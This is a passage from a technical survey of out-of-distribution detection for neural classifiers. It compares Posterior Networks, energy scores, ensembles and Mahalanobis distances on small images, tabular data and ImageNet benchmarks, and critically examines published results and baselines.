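average of −ln p_y over the Dirichlet distribution − λ · entropy of the Dirichlet distribution

The average rewards evidence for the correct class, and the entropy term discourages extremely sharp distributions. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 0.00001.

They also ran an ablation, removing or changing one component at a time. The results are AUC-PR in percent on the left-out classes, with α₀ as the score.

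| Version | Sensorless Drive | Segment |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.73 | 98.09 |
| Without flows | 31.15 | 35.49 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy loss | 82.63 | 95.92 |
| Flows trained after the encoder | 71.75 | 99.93 |

Without the flows, both results are below chance and within about three points of the lowest possible score. On Sensorless Drive, classification accuracy also fell from 98.02% to 55.38%, so part of the drop in OOD detection could come from the network working poorly overall. Segment is a cleaner test because accuracy fell only from 96.52% to 93.13%, yet OOD detection failed just as badly. The special loss matters much less. Training the flows afterwards on a finished encoder gave better results on one dataset and worse results on the other, which is encouraging for adding a density score to an existing classifier.

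The complete model also separated out-of-range images from MNIST digits perfectly. The encoder evidently mapped the out-of-range images to regions where every flow had almost no density.

### The Energy-Prior Network

Elflein's Energy-Prior Network uses the link between energy and α₀ to avoid needing external outliers or normalising flows. It sets the Dirichlet parameters to α_c = 1 + exp(z_c), so the exponentiated logits are the pseudo-counts, and their sum is also an unnormalised density over inputs. Training combines a classification loss with either contrastive divergence or VERA, and the samples these methods generate replace the external outliers.

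Adding 1 to each exponentiated logit prevents high confidence when all the logits are very negative, which negative weights alone could not do. In the earlier example with logits of −5 and −10, softmax confidence was 99.3%. With the added 1, the parameters are 1.0067 and 1.00005, and the confidence is 50.2%. If all the logits keep falling with distance, confidence tends to the minimum of 1/k. Elflein assumes that the logits keep falling and always observed this in the experiments, but only the restriction to negative weights guarantees it.

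On Fashion-MNIST, with the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution as the score, both versions reached 100% AUC-PR on out-of-range images and at least 85% on every other OOD set. Their classifiers were less accurate than one trained the ordinary way, at 90.17% and 91.55% against 93.99%. Both were also far too underconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 15 percentage points in one version and 76 in the other.

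### Feature collapse and the number of dimensions

All these scores fail if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, which is known as feature collapse. For example, a classifier trained on red balls and blue cubes can reach perfect accuracy by using colour alone. A red cube would then have the same features as a red ball, and even a perfect density estimate would give it the same high density, because the features don't include shape.

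Charpentier and colleagues' results with different encoders may show a partial form of this. They trained Posterior Networks on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN house numbers as OOD data. All figures except accuracy are AUC-PR in percent.

| Encoder | Accuracy (%) | SVHN, α₀ | SVHN, confidence | Out-of-range SVHN, α₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 78.58 | 57.72 | 72.21 | 100.0 |
| AlexNet | 80.81 | 67.05 | 73.4 | 99.64 |
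| VGG | 84.85 | 77.71 | 80.21 | 99.25 |
| ResNet | 87.86 | 72.25 | 79.92 | 99.94 |

Every encoder mapped the unscaled images far from the training data, but many ordinary house-number images must have landed where the flows had considerable density. Confidence in the predicted class detected these images better than α₀ did, even though α₀ is meant to measure familiarity. Poorly fitted flows could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove collapse.

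The usual remedy is to stop the network from shrinking differences between inputs too much. Van Amersfoort and colleagues penalise the network's gradients during training. Mukhoti and colleagues use residual layers with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input. A residual layer outputs x + g(x). If g changes by at most half as much as its input, two inputs one unit apart give outputs between 0.5 and 1.5 units apart, so the layer can't map them to the same point.

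This protection is incomplete. It preserves distances between pixel values, which are a poor measure of how much images differ in content. A network that reduces 3,072 pixel values to a few hundred features also has to give some different images the same features, whatever its individual layers do.

Keeping more dimensions makes density harder to estimate. Charpentier and colleagues tried encodings with 2, 6, 10 and 32 dimensions on the tabular datasets and found that performance dropped at 32. They advise using no more dimensions than classes. The size of the flow also matters. On Sensorless Drive, AUC-PR was 98.03% with a flow of two steps and 88.73% with the default of six. Gaussian scores still work with a thousand features or more, probably because a Gaussian's simple shape leaves less to estimate.

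### Do these models measure epistemic uncertainty?

Prior and Posterior Networks are evidential deep learning methods, in which a single network predicts a distribution over class probabilities. Their developers present the spread of that distribution as epistemic uncertainty, but *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) disputes this.

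Their main theorem covers several common losses, including those of the reversed Prior Network and the Posterior Network. If a network is flexible enough to minimise the loss perfectly, its parameters for an ID input become

α_c = 1 + (1/λ) · true probability of class c

The size of the training set doesn't appear in this formula. With λ = 0.01 and two equally likely classes, the result is (51, 51) whether the model was trained on a thousand examples or a million. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulates, but here the researcher fixes it by choosing λ. The Posterior Network does multiply by class size, but its flows can offset this by raising or lowering their densities at the training points.

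Shen and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. As they enlarged the training set, accuracy rose but the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The measured aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although it is supposed to be a property of the data. Jürgens and colleagues also question these measures in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), where they show that the learned uncertainty does not match a reference distribution.

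Shen and colleagues explain the OOD results using the energy penalty of Liu and colleagues. Evidential training pushes α₀ up to about 1/λ on ID data and, where outliers are available, down to k on them. Since energy is −ln α₀, this pushes energy down for ID inputs and up for outliers. On this view, an evidential model is an energy-based OOD detector with an added Dirichlet distribution. Smaller values of λ, which widen the gap between the two targets, generally improved AUROC on CIFAR-10.

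Shen and colleagues also found no clear benefit from flows or from training on outliers, which seems to contradict Charpentier and colleagues' ablation. The test data may explain the difference. Shen and colleagues used SVHN, Fashion-MNIST, Tiny ImageNet and corrupted ID images, whereas the ablation used tabular data with 18 and 49 features. None of the image sets was out-of-range, the type of data on which flows have the largest advantage over Prior Networks. Shen and colleagues also warn that density models can perform poorly even at moderate dimensions.

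α₀ can still be useful as an OOD score despite the critique, and Shen and colleagues still consider evidential models an efficient choice for OOD detection. The 2026 comparison by Paplhám and colleagues also supports treating OOD detection and epistemic uncertainty as separate abilities. To measure epistemic uncertainty, Shen and colleagues recommend training many networks on random subsets of the data, then training one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The resulting uncertainty shrank with more data, and OOD detection improved, especially on CIFAR-100. But this method requires training several networks, and avoiding that was the main attraction of evidential learning.

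In December 2025, Caprio and colleagues accepted much of the critique and returned to using multiple networks. They train several Posterior Networks from different random starts, but use only the class probabilities from each and ignore the spread of its Dirichlet distribution. These predictions and all their weighted averages form a credal set. If the networks' probabilities for "cat" range from 60% to 90%, the set contains every value in that range, and a wider set means more epistemic uncertainty. When the uncertainty is too high, the system declines to classify the input.

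Caprio and colleagues report strong OOD detection on natural datasets. Inputs far from the training data could be harder to detect from the width of the set of predictions alone. A Posterior Network that works as intended gives every class equal probability on such inputs, so all the networks would agree and the set would shrink to a single point. Total uncertainty, which they also measure, would still flag these inputs.

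## All the scores compared on small images and tabular data

Two works compare most of these scores, Charpentier and colleagues' paper introducing the Posterior Network and Elflein's thesis. Both come from the same research group in Munich. Charpentier and Zügner advised the thesis, and Günnemann, the paper's third author, supervised it. Neither comparison is neutral, because the paper also tests its own Posterior Network and the thesis its own Energy-Prior Network.

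### How the two comparisons work

| | Charpentier and colleagues | Elflein |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Segment, Sensorless Drive | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, Segment, Sensorless Drive |
| Network for images | Three convolutional and three dense layers; also VGG16 for CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-16-8 |
| Network for tabular data | Three layers of 64 units | Five layers of 100 units |
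| Repeats | Five training runs and five data splits | Five seeds, but one ensemble per dataset |
| Networks per ensemble | 10 | 5 |
| Dropout rate | 25% | 30% |
| OOD sets | Natural and out-of-range | Natural, constant, noise and out-of-range |

Charpentier and colleagues score every model by its confidence and by a second measure, which is α₀ for models that output a Dirichlet distribution and the variance of the predicted class's probability for ensembles and dropout. Elflein's thesis uses a single score for most models: variance for ensembles and dropout, confidence for the Posterior Network, and energy for the energy-based models. A poor result in the thesis may therefore be due to the score rather than the model.

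The paper's baselines don't include an ordinary single network, so only the thesis shows how the more elaborate methods compare with plain softmax confidence. Elflein chose the models in this comparison by classification accuracy, so the OOD sets did not influence the choice.

### Results on images

The next two tables assume that the columns in the thesis are in alphabetical order. *EBM OOD Detection*, the code that Elflein and three colleagues released with their 2021 paper on energy-based models, supports this because it treats Gaussian and uniform noise as two separate test sets. If the thesis averages the results on the two, a single ensemble will have a spread only on noise, as it does when the columns are read alphabetically. The spreads, 20 points on Fashion-MNIST and 31 on CIFAR-10, are also far too large to come from redrawing thousands of noise images, so the ensembles probably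 did much better on one kind of noise than on the other.

The same code scales pixel values to between −1 and 1, but the thesis mentions a range from 0 to 1. If the thesis experiments used the code's scaling, all their constant images are within the valid range, from black to white.

Here are the AUC-PR scores, in percent, for classifiers trained on Fashion-MNIST. "Joint energy model" means an energy-based model that learns the images and labels together.

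| Model and score | Constant | Noise | KMNIST | MNIST | NotMNIST | Out-of-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax confidence | 97.5 | 98.2 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 33.7 |
| Energy, trained with noise outliers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.8 | 93.9 | 82.7 | 30.7 |
| Outlier exposure with noise, confidence | 97.5 | 100.0 | 83.1 | 86.3 | 90.5 | 32.7 |
| MC dropout, variance | 92.1 | 95.8 | 90.9 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 57.1 |
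| Ensemble, variance | 49.4 | 65.2 | 53.0 | 48.6 | 53.5 | 98.0 |
| Joint energy model, energy | 48.9 | 45.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 67.4 | 95.1 |
| Prior Network, Dirichlet entropy | 96.7 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 71.1 |
| Posterior Network, confidence | 97.3 | 98.9 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 100.0 |

The ranking nearly reverses on the out-of-range set, the unscaled images. Energy, which is perfect on constants and noise, gets the lowest possible score there, while ensemble variance, which is close to chance on most sets, is almost perfect. Only the Posterior Network stays above 93% on every set, though the Prior Network is slightly better on average on the three natural sets (94.8% against 93.9%).

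CIFAR-10 gives a different order. "Natural" is the average over CIFAR-100, CelebA, LSUN, SVHN and Textures.

| Model and score | Constant | Noise | Natural | Out-of-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax confidence | 98.7 | 98.4 | 91.0 | 38.1 |
| Energy, trained with noise outliers | 99.9 | 100.0 | 90.6 | 76.8 |
| Outlier exposure with noise, confidence | 99.2 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 36.2 |
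| MC dropout, variance | 89.5 | 92.3 | 89.6 | 36.4 |
| Ensemble, variance | 34.7 | 68.4 | 56.7 | 99.6 |
| Joint energy model, energy | 32.0 | 31.1 | 60.8 | 31.5 |
| Prior Network, Dirichlet entropy | 94.5 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 85.1 |
| Posterior Network, confidence | 97.7 | 99.2 | 88.9 | 100.0 |
| Energy-Prior Network (contrastive divergence), Dirichlet entropy | 83.0 | 100.0 | 72.6 | 100.0 |
| Energy-Prior Network (VERA), Dirichlet entropy | 84.2 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 69.9 |

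On CIFAR-10, plain softmax confidence beats the Posterior Network on every natural set except faces, four of the five, and is slightly better on constants. The Posterior Network's advantage comes mainly from the out-of-range set, and its lead on noise is less than one point. There is little reason to prefer the Posterior Network here if the software reliably scales its inputs.

The joint energy model does well on out-of-range images when trained on Fashion-MNIST (95.1%) but almost as badly as possible when trained on CIFAR-10 (31.5%), so whether a score ranks these images as more or less uncertain than normal ones may depend on the training set.

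The VERA version of Elflein's own method also has an odd result. Its AUC-PR on out-of-range images is 69.9% with Dirichlet entropy as the score but 30.74% with energy, which is practically the minimum. Elflein reports that the energy of these networks always rose away from the training data in the experiments. This network is a counterexample if the columns are in alphabetical order.

### Results on tabular data

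| Model and score | Segment, constant | Segment, noise | Segment, left-out class | Sensorless, constant | Sensorless, noise | Sensorless, left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax confidence | 51.3 | 41.1 | 50.6 | 35.9 | 33.5 | 40.0 |
| Energy, trained with noise outliers | 97.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| Outlier exposure with noise, confidence | 96.5 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.9 |
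| MC dropout, variance | 93.1 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 64.3 | 52.5 | 34.6 |
| Ensemble, variance | 93.0 | 81.5 | 74.3 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 77.7 |
| Joint energy model, energy | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.9 |
| Prior Network, Dirichlet entropy | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.2 |
| Posterior Network, confidence | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.1 |

Softmax confidence easily detects constant and noise images but fails on every tabular set. The joint energy model fails on both of those image types, yet its results on tabular constants and noise are near-perfect.

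The test sets may explain part of this. *EBM OOD Detection* draws tabular constants and uniform noise from −5 to 5, although the thesis gives a range from −1 to 1. If the thesis used the wider range and scaled each feature to between 0 and 1, as Charpentier and colleagues did, nine in ten constant rows would lie outside the training range, some far outside. These rows would be a mild version of the out-of-range set, on which softmax confidence usually fails.

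The Posterior Network has a perfect score on Segment, but on the left-out classes of Sensorless Drive it scores 80.05%, almost 18 points below the energy score. That is its lowest result on any of the 20 test sets in the thesis, but every other method in this table has a lower minimum. The Prior Network's lowest result is 71.12%, and the remaining methods each score below 50% on at least one test set.

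Elflein tested how much density training contributes to the Energy-Prior Network on Sensorless Drive by removing the density term from its loss. AUC-PR fell from almost 100% to 44.75% on constants and 42.07% on noise, only about nine points better than the ordinary classifier. On the left-out classes, it fell from 95.57% to 78.89%. Removing the classification term instead left detection nearly unchanged, though the network could no longer classify (10.81% accuracy), so the labels contributed little to OOD detection on this dataset.

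### What training on noise adds

Half of the noise test set is uniform noise, which Elflein also used as outliers to train the energy, outlier exposure and Prior Network models. The thesis says the noise ranges from 0 to 1 in training and from −1 to 1 in testing, but the two ranges would be identical if the training noise went through the code's rescaling. A perfect result on noise therefore mostly shows that these models learned to detect the kind of noise they were trained on.

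Outlier exposure is the cleanest test of whether what a classifier learns from noise carries over to other inputs, because Elflein trained the ordinary classifier a little longer with noise and kept softmax confidence as the score.

| OOD data | Ordinary classifier | After training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, constant | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, natural average | 88.0 | 86.6 |
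| CIFAR-10, natural average | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| Segment, left-out class | 50.6 | 91.4 |
| Sensorless Drive, left-out classes | 40.0 | 60.9 |

Noise made almost no difference on images but a large one on tabular data, although the Sensorless Drive result varied by 17 points between runs. This is probably because a row of 18 independent random numbers can resemble a real measurement of an unknown class, whereas random pixels never resemble a face or a letter. Noise is an easy way to improve tabular classifiers, but it did not help on out-of-range images, where AUC-PR stayed between 32% and 39%.

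### Two scores from the same model

In Charpentier and colleagues' tables, the results depend heavily on the choice of score. The values below are AUC-PR, in percent, for CIFAR-10 classifiers with the small convolutional network. "Second score" is variance for dropout and the ensemble, and α₀ for the other two methods. Chance is about 32%.

| Model | SVHN, confidence | SVHN, second score | Out-of-range SVHN, confidence | Out-of-range SVHN, second score |
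|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 72.9 | 41.7 | 28.3 | 47.1 |
| Ensemble of ten | 77.8 | 55.2 | 63.2 | 90.0 |
| Prior Network | 67.1 | 56.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Posterior Network | 72.8 | 72.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Dropout is level with the Posterior Network on house numbers (SVHN) when scored by confidence, but looks far worse when the same network is scored by variance on the same images. For both dropout and the ensemble, variance is worse than confidence on ordinary SVHN images and better on unscaled ones. The Posterior Network ranks far ahead on SVHN if only variance is used, while the ensemble ranks first if only confidence is used.

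The ensemble's confidence also beats the Posterior Network's on both natural sets for MNIST (97.1% against 95.8% on Japanese characters, and 98.2% against 97.8% on clothing). Readers could easily miss this because the paper's main image tables compare only models that train a single network, and the ensemble appears in the appendix. On tabular data, the Posterior Network's confidence does far better than the ensemble's, with 98.3% against 54.8% on Segment and 72.9% against 50.0% on Sensorless Drive.

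One reviewer, in the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, objected that the measures of uncertainty behind the OOD results were unclear and noted that earlier work had consistently used mutual information. The paper's appendix compares two measures of disagreement, variance and mutual information, on MNIST, where they give similar results. The ensemble's AUC-PR on Japanese characters is 97.19% with variance and 97.44% with mutual information. The gap between confidence and disagreement on CIFAR-10 is larger.

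The ensemble's success on out-of-range images doesn't extend to VGG16. Its variance has an AUC-PR of 90.0% with the small network, but only 24.4%, which is below chance, with VGG16 on the standard CIFAR-10 split. This fits Ulmer and Cinà's analysis, in which detection depends on whether the networks happen to choose different classes far from the training data.

The Posterior Network is reliable on this set, but the set is an easy test. A version for MNIST that used mixtures of two Gaussians instead of flows classified only 76.4% of digits correctly. With α₀ as the score, its AUC-PR on Japanese characters was 73.3%, about 21 points below that of the version with flows, but it still separated unscaled characters perfectly.

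### Signs of faulty baselines

Elflein's ensembles are suspiciously underconfident. The next table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The last column estimates the ensemble's average confidence as its accuracy minus its gap.

| Training data | Gap, one network | Gap, ensemble | Accuracy, ensemble (%) | Estimated confidence, ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
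| CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 16.2 | 93.4 | 77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.3 | 16.7 | 94.4 | 78 |
| Segment | 2.4 | 15.7 | 97.0 | 81 |
| Sensorless Drive | 0.5 | 18.8 | 99.1 | 80 |

The ensemble's estimated confidence of 80% on Sensorless Drive is far too low to come from averaging five networks like the single one. The single network is right 98.6% of the time with an average confidence of at least 98%, so it must give the correct class an average probability of about 97% or more. An ensemble of five such networks would also give the correct class about 97% or more on average, and its confidence can't be lower than the probability it gives the correct class.

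The figures would make sense if one of the five networks gave useless predictions. The other four would still determine the predicted class, so accuracy would barely fall, but average confidence would drop to about four-fifths.

This would also explain the strange OOD results on images. Suppose four networks are certain of the right class for a clothing picture and the broken one is certain of another. The variance, averaged over ten classes, is 0.032. For an unfamiliar image, the four working networks might each split their probability 60–40 between the same two classes. The variance would then be only 0.024, so the image would rank as more familiar than the clothing picture. On out-of-range images, where all five networks might choose different classes, the variance could reach 0.08.

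This is an inference from the published numbers. According to the guide to Elflein's released code, a notebook builds the ensemble from a set of trained models, which neither confirms nor rules out the inference. Until someone checks, the ensemble results in the thesis are poor evidence about ensembles in general.

One of the paper's dropout results has a similar problem. For VGG16, AUC-PR is almost identical on ordinary and out-of-range house numbers: 51.39% and 51.38% by confidence, and 53.64% and 53.66% by variance. Multiplying every pixel by 255 should change AUC-PR more than that, and it did for every other model with this architecture.

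The likely cause is batch normalisation, which Charpentier and colleagues' VGG16 includes. It rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread, using statistics from the current batch during training and stored ones during testing. People often keep dropout on at test time by putting the whole network in training mode. Batch normalisation would then use the test batch's statistics and cancel the factor of 255. It would also make ordinary OOD images look more like training data, which may be why confidence detected SVHN much worse with VGG16 than with the small network (51.4% against 72.9%), even though VGG16 is more accurate. Variance, however, did better with VGG16 (53.6% against 41.7%).

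The paper's comparison was also unfair to Prior Networks. On CIFAR-10, the reversed version classified only 62.9% of images correctly with the small network and 64.8% with VGG16, compared with 76.5% and 84.9% for the Posterior Network. In the thesis, a Prior Network reached 91.8% accuracy, slightly above the Posterior Network's 90.9%, and an AUC-PR of 86.9% on SVHN. A better-trained version in the paper's appendix, with CIFAR-100 as outliers, almost matched the Posterior Network on SVHN when scored by α₀ (73.4% against 75.6%). Much of the Posterior Network's lead on natural images therefore seems to come from weak baselines. Its lead on out-of-range images is much better supported, since it appears in both works and with every encoder tested.

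Results from Shen and colleagues, who are outside the group and did not use an out-of-range set, suggest the same conclusion. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann have released their code and their trained Posterior Networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so others can test the networks against stronger baselines.

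## Results on ImageNet classifiers, and what tuning on outliers adds

The two Munich comparisons used small images and at most eleven classes. ImageNet-1K classifiers distinguish a thousand classes, usually take photographs of 224 to 384 pixels a side, and are often pretrained on a much larger dataset. The main finding from the small-scale comparisons, that a score can do well on natural images and fail on a plain grey square, also holds for these classifiers. But which score fails depends heavily on the network, so the ranking of scores on one classifier doesn't reliably predict the ranking on another.

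### Seventeen kinds of synthetic image

The best evidence on constant and noise inputs at this scale comes from the unit tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues. The 17 sets fall into four groups:

- **Single colours:** black, white, random shades of grey, and random colours.
- **Stripes:** three stripes in random colours, three stripes in which each colour channel is fully on or off, and 4 to 20 horizontal or vertical stripes.
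- **Pixel noise:** uniform noise, Gaussian noise around mid-grey, noise in which each colour value is fully on or off, and ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled.
- **Smooth patterns:** three versions of blurred noise, blurred versions of the shuffled photographs, and coloured blobs.

All the values lie in the valid range, so none of these sets resembles the out-of-range images on which Elflein's scores differed most. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%.

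The 400 black images differ only in size and file format, so after resizing, a network receives practically the same input 400 times. This explains why the published results for black images and for white images are all or nothing.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 classifiers, both transformers and convolutional networks, with accuracies from 77.7% to 87.2%. They combined each one with eleven scores. Five are familiar from earlier sections: softmax confidence, energy, the Mahalanobis distance, the relative Mahalanobis distance and the distance to nearby training features. The other six are:

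- The highest logit.
- KL-matching, which compares the predicted probabilities with the average prediction for each class and uses the closest match.
- ViM, which measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features, and adds this to the softmax as an extra logit.
- ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values and then computes the energy.
- Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the feature vector and the closest class mean.
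- Relative cosine, which applies softmax to those similarities.

They did not test ensembles, dropout or the likelihood of raw images, so these results don't show how disagreement behaves on constant images at this scale.

### Good on photographs, bad on plain colours

The table gives the average FPR95 in percent over the 64 classes of NINCO, the cleaned natural set, with the number of failed unit tests in brackets. The first three networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has almost 22,000 classes, before being trained on ImageNet-1K. DeiT3 was trained only on ImageNet-1K.

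| Score | ViT | ConvNeXt | BiT | DeiT3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.9 (0) | 47.2 (1) | 67.8 (11) | 67.3 (3) |
| Highest logit | 37.8 (0) | 41.1 (0) | 62.0 (10) | 72.8 (1) |
| Energy | 36.9 (0) | 43.3 (1) | 63.2 (10) | 87.6 (0) |
| KL-matching | 50.3 (0) | 54.9 (2) | 64.9 (11) | 64.6 (4) |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5 (0) | 49.6 (4) | 50.0 (0) | 64.0 (14) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2 (0) | 42.4 (5) | 45.1 (0) | 59.4 (14) |
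| ViM | 32.6 (2) | 41.5 (4) | 40.7 (0) | 60.0 (8) |
| ReAct | 38.5 (0) | 40.5 (0) | 57.1 (8) | 90.2 (6) |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.7 (0) | 51.8 (0) | 58.0 (0) | 74.4 (14) |
| Cosine | 46.0 (0) | 44.2 (0) | 51.6 (0) | 67.1 (7) |
| Relative cosine | 45.0 (0) | 42.6 (0) | 54.4 (0) | 56.9 (1) |

With DeiT3, the relative Mahalanobis distance is second best on NINCO but fails 14 of the 17 unit tests. Energy passes all 17 but accepts 87.6% of the NINCO photographs, only slightly better than the 95% that a random score would accept. With BiT, by contrast, every feature-based score except ReAct passes all the tests. ReAct fails eight, while softmax confidence fails eleven and accepts 81% of the photographs with shuffled pixels.

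Across the 26 classifiers, ViM and the two Mahalanobis distances did worst, each failing several unit tests on at least 21 classifiers. With the ConvNeXt in the table, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while softmax confidence rejected them all. Cosine and relative cosine each failed several tests on only seven classifiers.

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector. Its good results therefore fit Müller and Hein's explanation that plain images have short feature vectors, which the Mahalanobis distance wrongly scores as familiar. But length can't be the only cause, because the nearest-neighbour score also divides out the length and still fails 14 tests with DeiT3.

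Results from Elflein's small networks gave some reason to expect energy to fail on constants. That concern seems to apply less broadly, since energy rejects every plain colour with all four networks in the table. Energy's ten failures with BiT are on noise, blurred patterns and three-colour stripes.

### How often a score beats softmax confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to improve on softmax confidence consistently. Their detailed results let readers count the classifiers for which each alternative did better than softmax confidence on NINCO.

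| Score | Better FPR95 (of 26) | Better AUROC (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 16 | 6 |
| Energy | 11 | 5 |
| KL-matching | 16 | 20 |
| Mahalanobis | 15 | 22 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 22 | 26 |
| ViM | 17 | 22 |
| ReAct | 14 | 6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 10 | 13 |
| Cosine | 23 | 25 |
| Relative cosine | 23 | 25 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance wins every time by AUROC, so "hard to beat" is too pessimistic for it, but no alternative wins every time by FPR95. Energy often improves FPR95, which uses a loose threshold, while worsening the overall ranking that AUROC measures. For example, with a larger-input DeiT3 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, Energy lowered FPR95 from 61.8% to 56.3% but also lowered AUROC from 81.1% to 74.9%. The ROC curves cross here, as they did in Liu and colleagues' results on textures.

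Pretraining matters at least as much as the choice of score. Energy had a lower (better) FPR95 than softmax confidence on eight of the nine classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K alone, but on only one of the twelve without pretraining. For ConvNeXt, for example, energy's FPR95 was 43.3% with pretraining and 89.1% without.

ImageNet-21K contains many of the NINCO classes, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped on those classes and on the rest. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come mainly from having already seen the classes. High accuracy didn't guarantee good detection either. Four classifiers that started from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, reached accuracies of 86.2% to 87.2%. The two without further pretraining had FPR95 values of 61.9% and 64.9% with softmax confidence, no better than some less accurate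 networks.

Even the best combination, the pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, fails on some classes. It accepted as in-distribution 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with the ImageNet class "sea lion", and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. The seals are hard for people too, but the images contain enough information to identify most of them, since a transformer trained on the ImageNet-21K classes correctly labelled 92% as fur seals.

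### Five kinds of shift

A new object class is only one way for an input to be unfamiliar. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, built a benchmark called BROAD from twelve datasets and five kinds of shift, with ImageNet-1K as ID data:

- **New classes**, from three of the usual natural sets.
- **Adversarial attacks**, which are small changes to an image calculated to make a network misclassify it.
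- **Synthetic images** of ImageNet classes from two image generators.
- **Corruptions** at maximum strength: blur, added Gaussian noise, snow and brightness.
- **Multiple labels**, meaning photographs in which at least two known classes take up a large part of the picture.

BROAD adds noise to recognisable photographs, so it tests damage to familiar images rather than the pure noise used in the unit tests. BROAD also has no constant images.

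The table shows AUROC in percent, first for a vision transformer and then for ResNet-50. "All layers" averages the Mahalanobis distance over the network's layers, and "combined" fits a mixture of Gaussians to several existing scores.

| Score | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corruptions | Multiple labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.6 / 67.3 | 58.5 / 61.2 | 64.8 / 55.6 | 78.6 / 86.7 | 71.9 / 67.5 | 72.9 / 67.7 |
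| Energy | 95.5 / 73.8 | 59.7 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 57.7 | 83.8 / 91.1 | 71.3 / 61.6 | 75.3 / 68.8 |
| ViM | 95.8 / 81.6 | 56.9 / 62.9 | 61.0 / 53.3 | 79.8 / 87.0 | 68.5 / 49.0 | 72.4 / 66.8 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 / 72.3 | 74.8 / 68.9 | 69.0 / 55.4 | 83.3 / 75.2 | 63.4 / 38.9 | 77.6 / 62.2 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 / 72.7 | 85.6 / 71.5 | 72.5 / 60.9 | 95.6 / 89.4 | 26.1 / 30.0 | 73.8 / 64.9 |
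| Combined | 95.0 / 79.4 | 82.7 / 74.9 | 78.5 / 60.6 | 92.8 / 91.1 | 73.3 / 53.8 | 84.4 / 71.9 |

With ResNet-50, ViM beats softmax confidence by 14 points on new classes but trails it by almost 19 on multiple labels. On both networks, its average is slightly lower than softmax confidence's. Of the single scores shown, the Mahalanobis distance over all layers is the best on attacks, but it ranks most photographs with several known objects as more familiar than ordinary ImageNet photographs.

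Softmax confidence does relatively well on images with multiple labels, probably because the network divides its probability between the objects. To check whether detectors were only responding to the different source of the photographs, Guille-Escuret and colleagues made a similar set with only one known class per image, and every score was close to chance on it.

The low results on synthetic images are harder to interpret because a convincing generated picture of a dog still belongs to the class "dog". Accepting it is an error only if the application needs to exclude generated images. BROAD's other results show that methods that detect new classes well don't always detect other kinds of out-of-distribution data well. Combining scores helps on average, but with ResNet-50 the combined score in the table still does much worse than softmax confidence on images with multiple labels.

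### OpenOOD v1.5 and newer networks

OpenOOD v1.5 is the usual source for comparisons on ImageNet, and many of its results come from one network, ResNet-50. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, by Donghoon Lee and Shinjin Kang (October 2026), reproduces six of these results and tests the same scores on eleven public ImageNet classifiers, including recent transformers and ConvNeXt models. The wider test shows how far the ResNet-50 results generalise.

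The table gives AUROC in percent. It uses the near and far groups from OpenOOD v1.5, so the near group still contains SSB-hard, where about two-fifths of the images show known objects.

| Score | OpenOOD, ResNet-50, near | OpenOOD, ResNet-50, far | Eleven networks, near | Eleven networks, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0 | 85.2 | 77.2 | 85.2 |
| Highest logit | 76.5 | 89.6 | 75.5 | 84.4 |
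| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| KL-matching | 76.6 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 88.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 90.2 | 76.1 | 89.7 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 92.7 | 76.9 | 91.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | – | – | 79.9 | 92.3 |
| VarRatio | – | – | 82.0 | 93.8 |

On ResNet-50, energy matches softmax confidence on the near group and beats it by four points on the far group, but averaged over eleven networks it is five to seven points worse. Its AUROC on individual networks ranges from 52.5%, almost chance, to 90.4%. The results for ViM and nearest neighbours on the eleven networks are slightly inflated, because Lee and Kang tuned both scores on the test sets to give them every advantage.

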